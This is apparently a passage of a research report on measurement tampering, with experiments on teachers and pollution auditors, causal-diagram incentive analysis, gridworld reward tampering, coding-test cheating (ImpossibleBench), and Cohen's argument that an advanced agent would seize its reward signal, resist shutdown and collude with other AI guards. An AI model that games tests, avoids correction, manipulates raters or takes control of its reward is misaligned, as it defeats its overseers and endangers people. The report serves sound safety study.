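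Seva Mandir attached money to a number that had not mattered before, yet the number stayed fairly accurate and the process it monitored improved, contrary to what Campbell's law would suggest. Teachers in the camera schools were just as likely to be teaching when a visitor arrived, and after a year their pupils scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. In terms of the budget problem, the scheme raised the return on honest work while the seal kept the return on tampering low. The experiment changed pay and monitoring together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed, but Duflo, Hanna and Ryan attribute the improvement to the money, based on their model of the teachers' decisions.

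### Who pays the auditor?

A seal doesn't help when the measuring channel is a person with a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Here V is the factory's pollution, M is the auditor's report, and C includes the auditor's wish to be hired again.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent engineers to repeat auditors' measurements at factories without warning. Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all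 pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory had met the standard. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile plant would have cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Factories knew the audit dates in advance, so part of the gap could come from running the filters only on those days, much as Volkswagen's cars limited their emissions during laboratory tests. But that would not explain why so many readings landed just under the limit.

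The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things at once:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the factory could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

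False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and comparisons within the same firm showed more honest reporting under the new one, so the fall was not due to better auditors joining the scheme. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. An accurate M improved V here because somebody acted on it, as when the vault owner sees an empty plinth and calls the police.

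Some false reporting continued under the new system. 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings. Because the four changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show which of them a regulator could safely leave out.

### How general is Campbell's law?

*Campbell's Law*, a later journal article, asks whether the corruption Campbell described happens most of the time or only sometimes. The studies above don't give a single rate. Cheating was detectable in about one Chicago classroom in twenty, whereas more than a quarter of readings under Gujarat's old audit system were false. These figures are hard to compare directly because they use different units. Pressure alone, however, is a poor predictor of tampering. The Rajasthan teachers had half their usual salary at stake and mostly didn't tamper with the measurement. In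 Gujarat, the same firms were more or less honest depending on who paid them and who checked their work.

Formal safeguards are also a poor predictor of tampering. Gujarat already limited how long a firm could audit the same factory and threatened dishonest auditors with the loss of their licence. Campbell noticed something similar in Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate precautions and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

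Campbell wanted researchers to study indicators that seemed to resist corruption, such as the US census and cost-of-living index. But both kinds of statistic have been vulnerable in other countries. Martinez recalls that the Soviet Union executed the officials who ran its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory, and that Cavallo used online shop prices in 2013 to expose manipulation of Argentina's inflation figures.

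A government's growth figures may remain informative under some conditions. Poor countries can lose access to cheap loans and grants when their reported income passes a threshold. Among countries that began below the threshold, Martinez found no sign that autocracies exaggerated their growth more than democracies did until the countries had passed it and lost that access. The gap was also absent among countries that had signed up to the International Monetary Fund's standard for publishing economic data. The standard may make figures harder to falsify, but governments choose whether to sign up, and those with the most to hide may stay out.

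## How does a causal diagram show that an agent has a reason to tamper?

In the budget problem, we could predict tampering because we knew exactly what a unit of each activity returned. Designers seldom have such numbers for a new AI system, but they often know roughly what can affect what. They can draw this knowledge as a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with added nodes for the agent's decisions and for what it maximises. They can then use the diagram to work out which parts of the world the agent could benefit from influencing.

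### Reading the diagram

Squares are decision nodes, where the agent chooses an action. Diamond shapes are utility nodes, which hold the numbers whose expected total the agent maximises. Circles are chance nodes, which cover everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond shape stands for causal influence, as in an ordinary causal graph. An arrow into a square is an information link, usually dotted, which shows what the agent knows when it decides. The agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can depend only on that information. If the vault's guard has an information link from the picture but not from the vault, the guard can't react to a theft until the picture changes.

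For the vault, A becomes a decision node, and a utility node R holds the reward, which depends on the picture:

A → V → M → R

A → C → M → R

According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the variable lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) from a decision node to a utility node in the diagram. V and C both lie on such a path. Rain that blurs the picture doesn't, because the guard can't change the weather. A log that the guard writes and nobody reads doesn't either, because it has no effect on the reward.

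Researchers initially required only one half of the test. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) counted an incentive whenever an agent would gain from controlling a variable, whether or not it could. Carey, Langlois and colleagues point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that, under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. They added the requirement that the agent's decision can affect the variable. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls an incentive that meets both conditions an "instrumental control incentive".

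### The definition behind the test

Take an agent that is following its best policy, and pick a variable X. Now imagine that X takes the value it would have had if the agent had made some other decision d, while the agent's real decision still has all its other effects. If the expected utility changes, the agent's decision affects its utility through X. In symbols, there is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, we can find a situation the agent might face and an alternative d such that

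E[U(X_d) | what the agent knows] ≠ E[U | what the agent knows]

where U(X_d) is the utility in the imagined case. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the same idea with two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. X has an incentive on it if the first copy influences the agent's utility.

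Suppose the vault's guard must choose between patrolling and taping a photograph of the diamond over the camera lens. The diamond stays in the vault 90% of the time if the guard patrols and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The reward is 1 if the camera's image shows a diamond and 0 otherwise. Patrolling earns 0.9 on average, while taping up the photograph always earns 1, so the best policy is to tape up the photograph.

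To test C, we uncover the lens, as if the guard had patrolled, and keep everything else as it is under that policy. The expected reward falls to 0.5, so the guard has an incentive to control C. To test V, we leave the photograph up and give the diamond the 90% chance of being safe that it would have had if the guard had patrolled. The expected reward stays at 1. With these numbers, the guard has a reason to influence the camera but none to protect the diamond, although both lie on a path to the reward.

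### Why a path proves so little

Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision node is compatible with an incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. "Compatible" means that at least one set of probabilities for that graph produces the incentive. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but if there is a path, we still need the numbers to tell whether the incentive exists, because an arrow allows one variable to depend on another without requiring it. For example, the vault's diagram allowed an incentive on V, but there was none with the numbers we used.

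For this reason, Everitt and colleagues use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental goal is absent, and they say that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. One exception they mention is a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. The budget problem is another, since its diagram is the same in all four rows of the table but the agent tampers only in the two where tampering has the larger return. The test gives only a yes or no answer and doesn't measure how strong the incentive is.

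The diagram also doesn't show which way the agent has an incentive to influence a variable. Suppose the owner's software rejects still photographs, so taping one up earns the guard 0. Its best policy is then to patrol. The guard still has an incentive to control C, because covering the lens would cut its expected reward from 0.9 to 0, but the incentive is now to keep the lens clear.

An agent can change a variable by accident even when the diagram has no path that gives it a reason to. A guard with no reason to touch the camera could still knock it off the wall. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for an agent to intend an outcome and arrives at the same graphical test. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob would no longer want to start the fire if the insurer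 were going to pay anyway, but he still would if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payout but not the damage to the car.

The one-sided test is still useful for design. If a designer can change what an agent maximises so that no path to its utility runs through the measuring channel, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper, however capable it becomes. For example, an agent could judge future states by its current reward function, which its later actions can't change. Everitt and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, this removes the reason to influence the reward function. They suggest a similar approach to sensor tampering, in which rewards are based on the agent's beliefs about the world.

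### Adding the lens to the model

Everitt and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning. Time passes in steps. At step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ, and the next state depends only on those two. Each state brings a reward Rₜ. The effect of the first action on the next reward is

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

In the basic version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. The diagram has no separate node for a camera. If we treated the camera as part of the state, the diagram would not distinguish moving a diamond from covering the lens.

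To represent input tampering, they add two variables at each step. The observation Oₜ is what the reward function sees. The observation function Θᴼₜ fixes how Oₜ depends on the features of the world that matter for the task:

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θᴼₜ)

In this report's letters, those features in Sₜ are V, Θᴼₜ is C and Oₜ is M. The next observation function depends on the current state and action, because an agent standing in the right place can change the lens. Two paths now lead from the first action to the next reward:

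A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

An agent follows the upper path when it pushes a real diamond into the goal area and the lower path when it tapes a picture of a diamond to its lens. The lower path would exist even if the rule that turns observations into reward were exactly what the designer wanted.

The agent may also be able to reach the program that computes the reward. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right moves, which could in principle include code that rewrites the score. For this case, Everitt and colleagues add a variable Θᴿₜ, the reward function in force at step t, and compare it with Θᴿ*, the one the designers intended. The observed reward is R(Sₜ; Θᴿₜ) and the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θᴿ*). The user and the agent can both change the reward function between steps, so there is another path:

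A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂

Here Θᴿ belongs to C because it helps determine the reward, which is M. For simplicity, this model gives the reward function the true state as input, so the agent can tamper with the function even when the function has perfect information.

### Working the gridworld

In the version with the lens, a standard agent fills its four-tile view with fake diamonds because they can yield a reward of up to 4 per step. The grid contains only one real diamond, so the agent could get at most 1 per step without the fakes.

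The fakes take longer to set up, since the agent has to visit the special tile once for each. Suppose the honest plan takes 3 moves and then earns 1 per step, while the plan with fakes takes 12 moves and then earns 4 per step. After 15 steps, both plans have earned 12. The honest plan is better in a shorter episode, but over 20 steps it earns 17 and the plan with fakes earns 32. A designer who tested the agent only in short episodes might see no tampering.

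The version for reward-function tampering has no fakes. It adds a user and two special tiles, one that sets the reward for each rock in the goal area and one that sets the reward for each diamond. Standing on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The values are wrong at the start, so the agent gains reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. If the agent visits the user, both values change to the intended ones. The designers assume that the agent will not bypass the user or step on the tiles.

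The grid has one diamond and two rocks. If the agent can push any of them into the goal area, the best it can do under each reward function is as follows:

| Reward function | What the agent collects | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial: rocks +1, diamonds −1 | both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Corrected by the user: rocks −1, diamonds +1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
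| Tampered with: both +1 | everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent therefore sets both values to +1 and collects everything. Of the three outcomes, only the correction serves the user, and it gives the agent the lowest observed reward. So the agent would have a reason to avoid the user even if it could not reach the special tiles.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained agents in an earlier version of this gridworld, where an agent could change the rules by pushing words around, as in the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. A standard reinforcement-learning agent quickly discovered that tampering brought more reward. It collected more reward than an agent that judged its plans by the current reward function, but was much worse at gathering diamonds. The researchers had made the exploit easy to reach, so the result shows that ordinary training can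 find such an exploit, but not how often it would in a larger world. Language models can show a similar gap without training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) reports that in a gridworld where an agent can exploit its observations, GPT-5-mini earned an observed reward of 13.26 but a hidden, intended reward of only 3.41.

### When the agent needs the same camera

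An agent that covers the lens may also be covering its own eyes. In the lens model, the agent and the reward function share the observation Oₜ, so an information link runs from O₂ to the agent's next action. O₂ can then affect reward directly or through what the agent does next:

O₂ → R₂

O₂ → A₂ → S₃ → O₃ → R₃

The direct path from the observation to the reward gives the agent a reason to make the observation look good. The longer path, through the agent's actions, gives it a reason to keep the observation accurate, because it can act better if it knows where things are. Everitt and colleagues state a general rule that if every path from an observation to the reward passes through the agent's own actions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the observation is to make it more informative about something else. A shared observation has both kinds of path, so the agent has to weigh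 the benefit of making it look better against the loss of accurate information.

If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera and still see where it is going. Tampering then has less of a downside, so the net incentive to tamper grows. Even with a shared camera, the downside may be small, because the policy in the gridworld can use everything the agent has seen so far. An agent that remembers where the goal area is doesn't need a clear view to get there.

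In practice, an agent's observations are often separate from the measurement that determines its reward. For example, a code-writing model can read the task and the program directly, while its reward comes from a test report, so it can fake the report without losing any information it needs.

A human rater has to look at a system's behaviour before judging it, so the behaviour can also influence the rater. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues therefore place the rater's preferences on a path from behaviour to feedback. They also consider giving the rater an AI helper that points out mistakes and attempts at manipulation. This may make manipulation harder, but the preferences are still on the path, and the system also has an incentive to deceive the helper.

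### What the diagram takes for granted

A diagram can rule out a reason to tamper only if it includes every relevant arrow. If the vault's owner forgets that the guard can reach the camera cable, the diagram will have no path through the cable, and the test will wrongly show that the guard has no reason to tamper.

The test can also go wrong when two systems learn together. Carey and colleagues' theorem covers a single decision. When an agent makes many moves, *Incentives from a causal perspective* suggests treating its whole policy as one decision, though this no longer shows which move an incentive belongs to. That doesn't work with more than one agent. In a common design called actor-critic, an actor chooses actions and a critic scores them. The actor maximises the critic's score, which depends on the action but not on the state that follows, so no path runs from the actor's choice through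 the state to its utility. But the critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the state. If tampering raises the real reward, testing the actor alone would miss the problem.

The diagram also assumes that the agent maximises what is in the utility node. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis imperfectly predicts the behaviour of agents "smart enough" to do what helps them reach their goals. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and says that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem. The guard won't use the photograph if nothing it has learned connects covered lenses with reward. Everitt and colleagues leave open what sort of agent could exploit a tampering path, but suggest that it might not need advanced causal reasoning.

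The model also assumes that time comes in discrete steps and that the agent has well-defined channels for acting and observing. Using discrete steps should make little difference if they are short enough. Well-defined channels are a stronger assumption for an agent that can alter the computer it runs on, since its actions might then change what it can do or see.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent learns during deployment, in the same environment that computes its reward. An agent can gain from tampering only if its actions can affect the process that produces the reward. The researchers expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data first and learn later, but they don't work out the details.

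Finally, someone has to decide which part of the world counts as the reward function. The two special tiles in the gridworld are ordinary parts of the environment, and stepping on them is a legal move. It counts as tampering only because Everitt and colleagues designate those tiles as the reward function and specify that the agent should stay off them. They accept that nobody could identify reward-function tampering in a standard Markov decision process without such an interpretation.

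## Where does legitimate influence on a measurement end and tampering begin?

The special tiles in the gridworld were off limits only because the designers said so. The boundary is harder to find in ordinary work, where an agent can have good reasons to act on the measuring channel. The vault's guard may turn the camera to follow the diamond, clean the lens or repair a broken gauge. A system that depends on a human rater may give a sound argument for its answer or flatter the rater. A teacher may drill pupils on the kinds of question on the test, and a code-writing model may correct a faulty unit test. All of these can raise M, and most leave V unchanged.

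### Four tests

One test is whether the relationship between the world and the input stays within its intended range of variation, which is how Everitt and colleagues identify input tampering. They define this relationship, loosely, by how the input would change if someone changed a relevant feature of the world. In the vault example, the test is whether the picture would change if someone removed the diamond now. It would change if the lens were clean, but not if a photograph covered the lens.

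We could draw the line in at least three other ways, by asking whether the action raises M only by raising V, whether M is still as informative about V afterwards, or whether the designers would approve of the action if they knew everything about it.

| Action | Only through V? | M as informative as before? | Within the intended range? | Informed approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the camera to follow the diamond | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
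| Cleaning the lens | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repairing a gauge | No | Yes | If the agent may touch it | Usually |
| Giving a rater a sound argument | No | If the rater can check it | Usually | Usually |
| Flattering a rater | No | Usually not | No | No |
| Teaching to the test | Partly | Usually not | Depends on the test's purpose | Depends on the test's purpose |
| Correcting a faulty unit test | No | Yes | If the agent may edit tests | Depends on who agreed to it |

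The first test is the easiest to apply, since it needs only the causal graph, but it would forbid a guard to wipe the lens. The second does much better, and it also separates the two ways of influencing a rater. Suppose a rater working alone approves 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, which makes a correct answer 2.3 times as likely as a wrong one to be approved. Arguments and flattery can both change these rates without changing any answer. With arguments that the rater can check, the rates become 95% and 10%, because the arguments for wrong answers fail when checked, and the ratio rises to 9.5. With flattery, the rates become 90% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

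*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly distinguishes rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, from manipulation, which deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. This distinction is difficult to apply when an argument is too complicated for the rater to check. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks don't reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

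Keeping a measurement informative isn't enough to make an influence on it legitimate. A system that flatters its rater by the same amount in every answer leaves the ranking of its answers intact, but more of them now clear a fixed pass mark. Selective repair is a subtler problem. Suppose half of a large set of gauges read 1 too high and half read 1 too low, and an agent repairs only the ones that read too low. Each repair corrects a real error, and the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5, but the average reading rises by 0.5 with no change in V. An agent can also get better information by unacceptable means. Everitt and colleagues mention one that forcefully interrogates its user about their preferences.

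The faulty unit test shows why permission matters. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written description, for example by expecting 5 where the right answer was 4. It told models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, and counted any pass as cheating. Changing the 5 back to a 4 would make the test a better measure of whether the code works, but it would still break the rules. When models could stop and flag the problem for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. A developer who receives the flag can then correct the test, which the model was not allowed to do.

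### Improvement and gaming

Research on strategic classification studies the same boundary for people who face a scoring rule, such as borrowers or job applicants. Each person changes their features if the gain in score is worth the cost. Much of the earlier work treated all such changes as gaming. Miller and colleagues call it improvement if the average V rises, which can happen even when the rule uses only a downstream feature. Some numbers show how much depends on people's costs. Let a pupil's study, knowledge and test score be the three variables in their example:

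study → knowledge → score

The pupil can change how much they study and can also raise the score directly with test tricks. One number in the cost function determines whether the cost of doing both is lower or higher than the sum of the separate costs. If that number is −0.5 and the direct cost of studying has a weight of 1, the pupil studies 0.5 units more, knowledge rises by 0.5 and the score rises by 1. If it is +0.5, perhaps because study and test practice take up the same evenings, the pupil studies 0.5 units less. Knowledge then falls by 0.5 but the score still rises by 1, so someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two cases apart.

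Even in the good case, half the rise in the score came from test tricks. Miller and colleagues' definition applies to the rule as a whole, so a test can meet it while prompting a good deal of gaming along with some learning.

Their theorem that designing for improvement requires causal knowledge has a fairly simple proof. Suppose we have a method for designing rules that encourage improvement, and we know that two variables are directly linked but not which causes which. We call the second variable the goal and make it too hard for people to directly change anything except the first. If the first causes the second, the method will find a rule that improves the goal. If the second causes the first, no change to the first can help, and the method will report failure. Repeating this for every link reveals which variable is the cause in each. The proof assumes that people can always raise an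 effect, on average, by changing its cause.

Past records alone generally can't reveal those directions, so a working method needs another source of causal information, which could be people's responses themselves. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) describes a decision-maker who uses strategic behaviour to find out which features affect the outcome. This requires seeing the outcome as well as the score, so the vault's owner could do the same only by sometimes opening the vault.

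### Counting only the approved paths

A designer could also try to remove the reward for tampering without recognising which actions are tampering. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A path-specific objective scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action.

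In the vault, C is delicate, and the default is to leave the camera alone. Of the two paths in the vault's diagram, the objective counts the first and ignores the second:

A → V → M → R

A → C → M → R

If a is the action under consideration and d is the default, the guard maximises the expected value of

R(V under a, C under d)

Suppose the lens has fogged up, so that the picture shows the diamond only half the time when it is there and never when it is gone. The guard has time for only one job. As before, the diamond stays safe 90% of the time if the guard patrols and 50% of the time if the guard does something else.

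| Action | Diamond safe | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 90% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Clean the lens | 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tape up a photograph | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |

The ordinary guard tapes up the photograph, and the path-specific guard patrols. But the path-specific guard gives cleaning the lens and covering it the same score, because both effects travel along the path that the designer removed. To reward cleaning, the designer would have to split C into the fog on the glass and the objects in front of it, and approve only the path through the fog. The designer can't derive that split from the original graph without also knowing what a lens is for.

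The default creates difficulties too. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. A path-specific agent takes the long way round, but uses the short path if the person ends up in the river by accident. Farquhar and colleagues say this flexibility is often desirable, but it is less so in the vault. If the wind blows a photograph of a diamond over the lens and the default is to keep the camera as it now is, the camera's picture will show a diamond whatever happens, and the guard no longer has a reason to patrol.

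Removing the incentive to influence something doesn't prevent the influence. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate, meaning that the system had no incentive to change them, slowed the change in those preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove. Outside a simulator, it is also hard to estimate how the delicate part would have developed over several steps, because experiments alone can't identify those effects.

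### When the agent can change what people want

Preferences are an especially difficult case because they help determine what V is. If a system changes what its user wants, the user may sincerely give higher ratings.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this with a reward function that depends on the person's current state of mind. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing. The original Bob values each step at −100 if the AI shows him the theories and at 10 if it does nothing. The converted Bob values them at 100 and −100. Over three steps, the totals are as follows:

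| What the AI does | By the original Bob's values | By the converted Bob's values | By Bob's values at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows theories every time | −300 | 300 | 100 |

An AI that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will therefore change what he wants. His later ratings accurately reflect his new preferences, so M remains informative, and he would then approve of what the AI did. Informed approval gives no clear answer unless we specify whether Bob must approve before or after the change.

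Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges. Many people who object to converting Bob would accept nudging Diana, but the two problems are mathematically identical, so no rule based only on the states, actions, rewards and transitions can prohibit one and allow the other.

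Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument partly depends on the model leaving out relevant differences, such as whether the AI told the truth, but they doubt that designers could identify and include everything relevant. A more detailed graph could distinguish Bob from Diana, but someone would first have to decide that truth matters and add a node for it.

People change their minds even without an AI, which makes it hard to draw the line by comparing their preferences with what they would have been without it. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the choices over sessions spanning up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to the same question about 6–20% of the time. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed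 to vary at random. Anyone setting a baseline would have to treat one of these answers, or some mixture of them, as the person's real view.

The alternatives also involve taking sides:

- Keeping to the course that preferences would have taken without the AI means that the AI can't help someone like Diana improve on it.
- Using the person's initial preferences can lock them in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it will keep him that way.
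- Requiring every version of the person to be at least as well off as with no AI leaves only inaction for both Bob and Diana.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both at each step and in total. This replaces a yes-or-no boundary with a limit on the amount of change, but the appropriate baseline still depends on cultural and developmental context.

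### What the graph can settle

Whether an action was tampering is largely a factual question once someone has specified V, the normal working of C and a default for comparison. We can then test whether removing the diamond would change the picture, or work out how much of a higher score came through V. The graph can't specify these things, because it has the same arrow from the guard to the lens whether the guard wipes the lens or covers it.

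Designers usually write the specifications, so calling something tampering doesn't by itself make it wrong. Miller and colleagues point out that people who call something "gaming" are often judging it morally from the point of view of whoever runs the system. They cite an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to gain some control over a rule that affects them.

Sometimes the designers haven't decided what they want to allow. In a simulated customer-service test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had to follow an airline policy against changing basic economy bookings. It found sequences of permitted steps that got customers the changes they wanted. The model gamed a rule rather than tampering with a measurement, but the case raises the same question about what the designers intended. The benchmark scored it as a failure. In comments that thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*,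 Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving and added that it could count as reward hacking in other contexts. The model stopped when the policy stated that the aim was to prevent changes by any route.

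## Would a capable learner come to pursue the reward signal itself?

A guard gains from covering the lens only if it is after the picture rather than the diamond. The vault examples assumed that it was, since the guard maximised a reward that depended on the picture. A learning system has to work out from experience what its reward depends on, and in its experience the picture has usually shown correctly whether the diamond was there. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced learner would suspect that its reward came from the signal, test the idea, and then take control of the signal.

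### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Cohen discusses this example in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The box removes the difficulty of working out what people want, so any remaining problem comes from how the number reaches the agent.

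Here V is how good the world is, M is the number the camera reads, and C includes whatever stands between the camera and the box. The agent has at least two ways to explain its past rewards:

- The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and so tracks the state of the world.
- The proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera reads.

If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always been the same. Bayes' rule gives the odds on the proximal hypothesis after any run of rewards:

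odds afterwards = odds before × P(rewards | proximal) / P(rewards | distal)

Both hypotheses predict every past reward equally well, so the fraction is 1. An agent that initially gave the proximal hypothesis a 1% chance still gives it 1% after a million steps.

The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses against each other with a sheet of paper. It writes 1.0 on the paper and holds it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1.0. The agent receives 1.0, because the program reads whatever number is in front of the camera. Suppose the agent thinks a glitch would produce this result one time in a thousand if the distal hypothesis were true. One test then raises the probability of the proximal hypothesis from 1% to 91%, and a second, independent test raises it to 99.99%.

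No experiment can give the opposite result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. Designers might try to teach the agent otherwise by covering the lens during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as wrong. But that experience also fits a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward equals what the camera reads whenever nobody is pressing the button. Cohen told Hear This Idea that enough complications of this kind might lead an agent to dismiss the proximal hypothesis, and would like someone to find out whether they do.

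### When the test is worth making

The agent doesn't have to believe the proximal hypothesis to test it. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a 1% chance, has 10,000 steps left, and could raise its reward from 0.6 to 1.0 per step if the hypothesis were true. The expected gain from finding out is

0.01 × 10,000 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 40

The test costs at most one step's reward, which is never more than 1. Changing the numbers shows when the agent would not bother:

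| Chance given to the proximal hypothesis | Steps left | Expected gain | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 40 | Yes |
| 1% | 5 | 0.02 | No |
| One in a billion | 10,000 | 0.000004 | No |
| One in a billion | 1 trillion | 400 | Yes |

An agent with a short horizon ignores even a fairly plausible hypothesis, and one with a long enough horizon tests an absurd one.

In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the full argument:

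1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an enormous bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. The agent has enough ways of acting that some plan would give it lasting control, which Cohen takes to mean control of the world.
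6. It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test, and the last two imply that covering the camera leads to catastrophe. Among the first four, the argument depends most on the third. A chess program could explain its rewards by supposing that they come from winning at chess. The rival explanation involves a planet, a computer and a simulated game whose result someone could tamper with, which is so much more complicated that the program would have no reason to consider it. An agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job can form the proximal hypothesis with little added complexity. The third assumption therefore becomes more plausible as agents take on more general work.

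The fifth matters most for the scale of the harm, because if no plan would give the agent lasting control, it may still tamper, but people can stop it.

### Securing the signal

People will notice and switch off an agent that has learned it can get a reward of 1.0 from a sheet of paper. If the agent cares about reward over a long future, it has a reason to stop them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could remove the photograph.

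The agent also never reaches a point where it has no reason to protect the signal further. Suppose more defences would raise its chance of uninterrupted maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Over 10,000 steps that adds only 0.009 to its expected reward, but using energy on those defences doesn't reduce its reward unless the reward depends on energy in some way. Cohen suggests it would even build defences against comets. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and under the sixth assumption they lose the competition for it.

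Using other AI systems as guards may not help. If they also want reward, the most capable agent can offer to secure their reward along with its own in exchange for their silence.

Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, because an agent that tampers visibly but can't prevent its own shutdown loses its future reward. This reasoning holds only for agents that care about what happens after the current task, since other agents have little to lose if someone discovers the tampering later.

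### Designs that avoid the conclusion

Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid this outcome and their concerns about each. Cohen explains how they work in the Hear This Idea interview:

- A myopic agent cares only about its next few rewards, so testing costs too much of the time it cares about. The designers have to enforce the limit, however. If an agent has an hour to collect reward but could break the clock in an hour and a half, then the relevant question is how fast it can break a clock, not how fast it can take over the world. Cohen's version adds a sealed room, in which a human operator sits with the agent and the agent cares only about reward it gets before the operator leaves. It might still manipulate the operator, but it gains nothing from what happens outside later.
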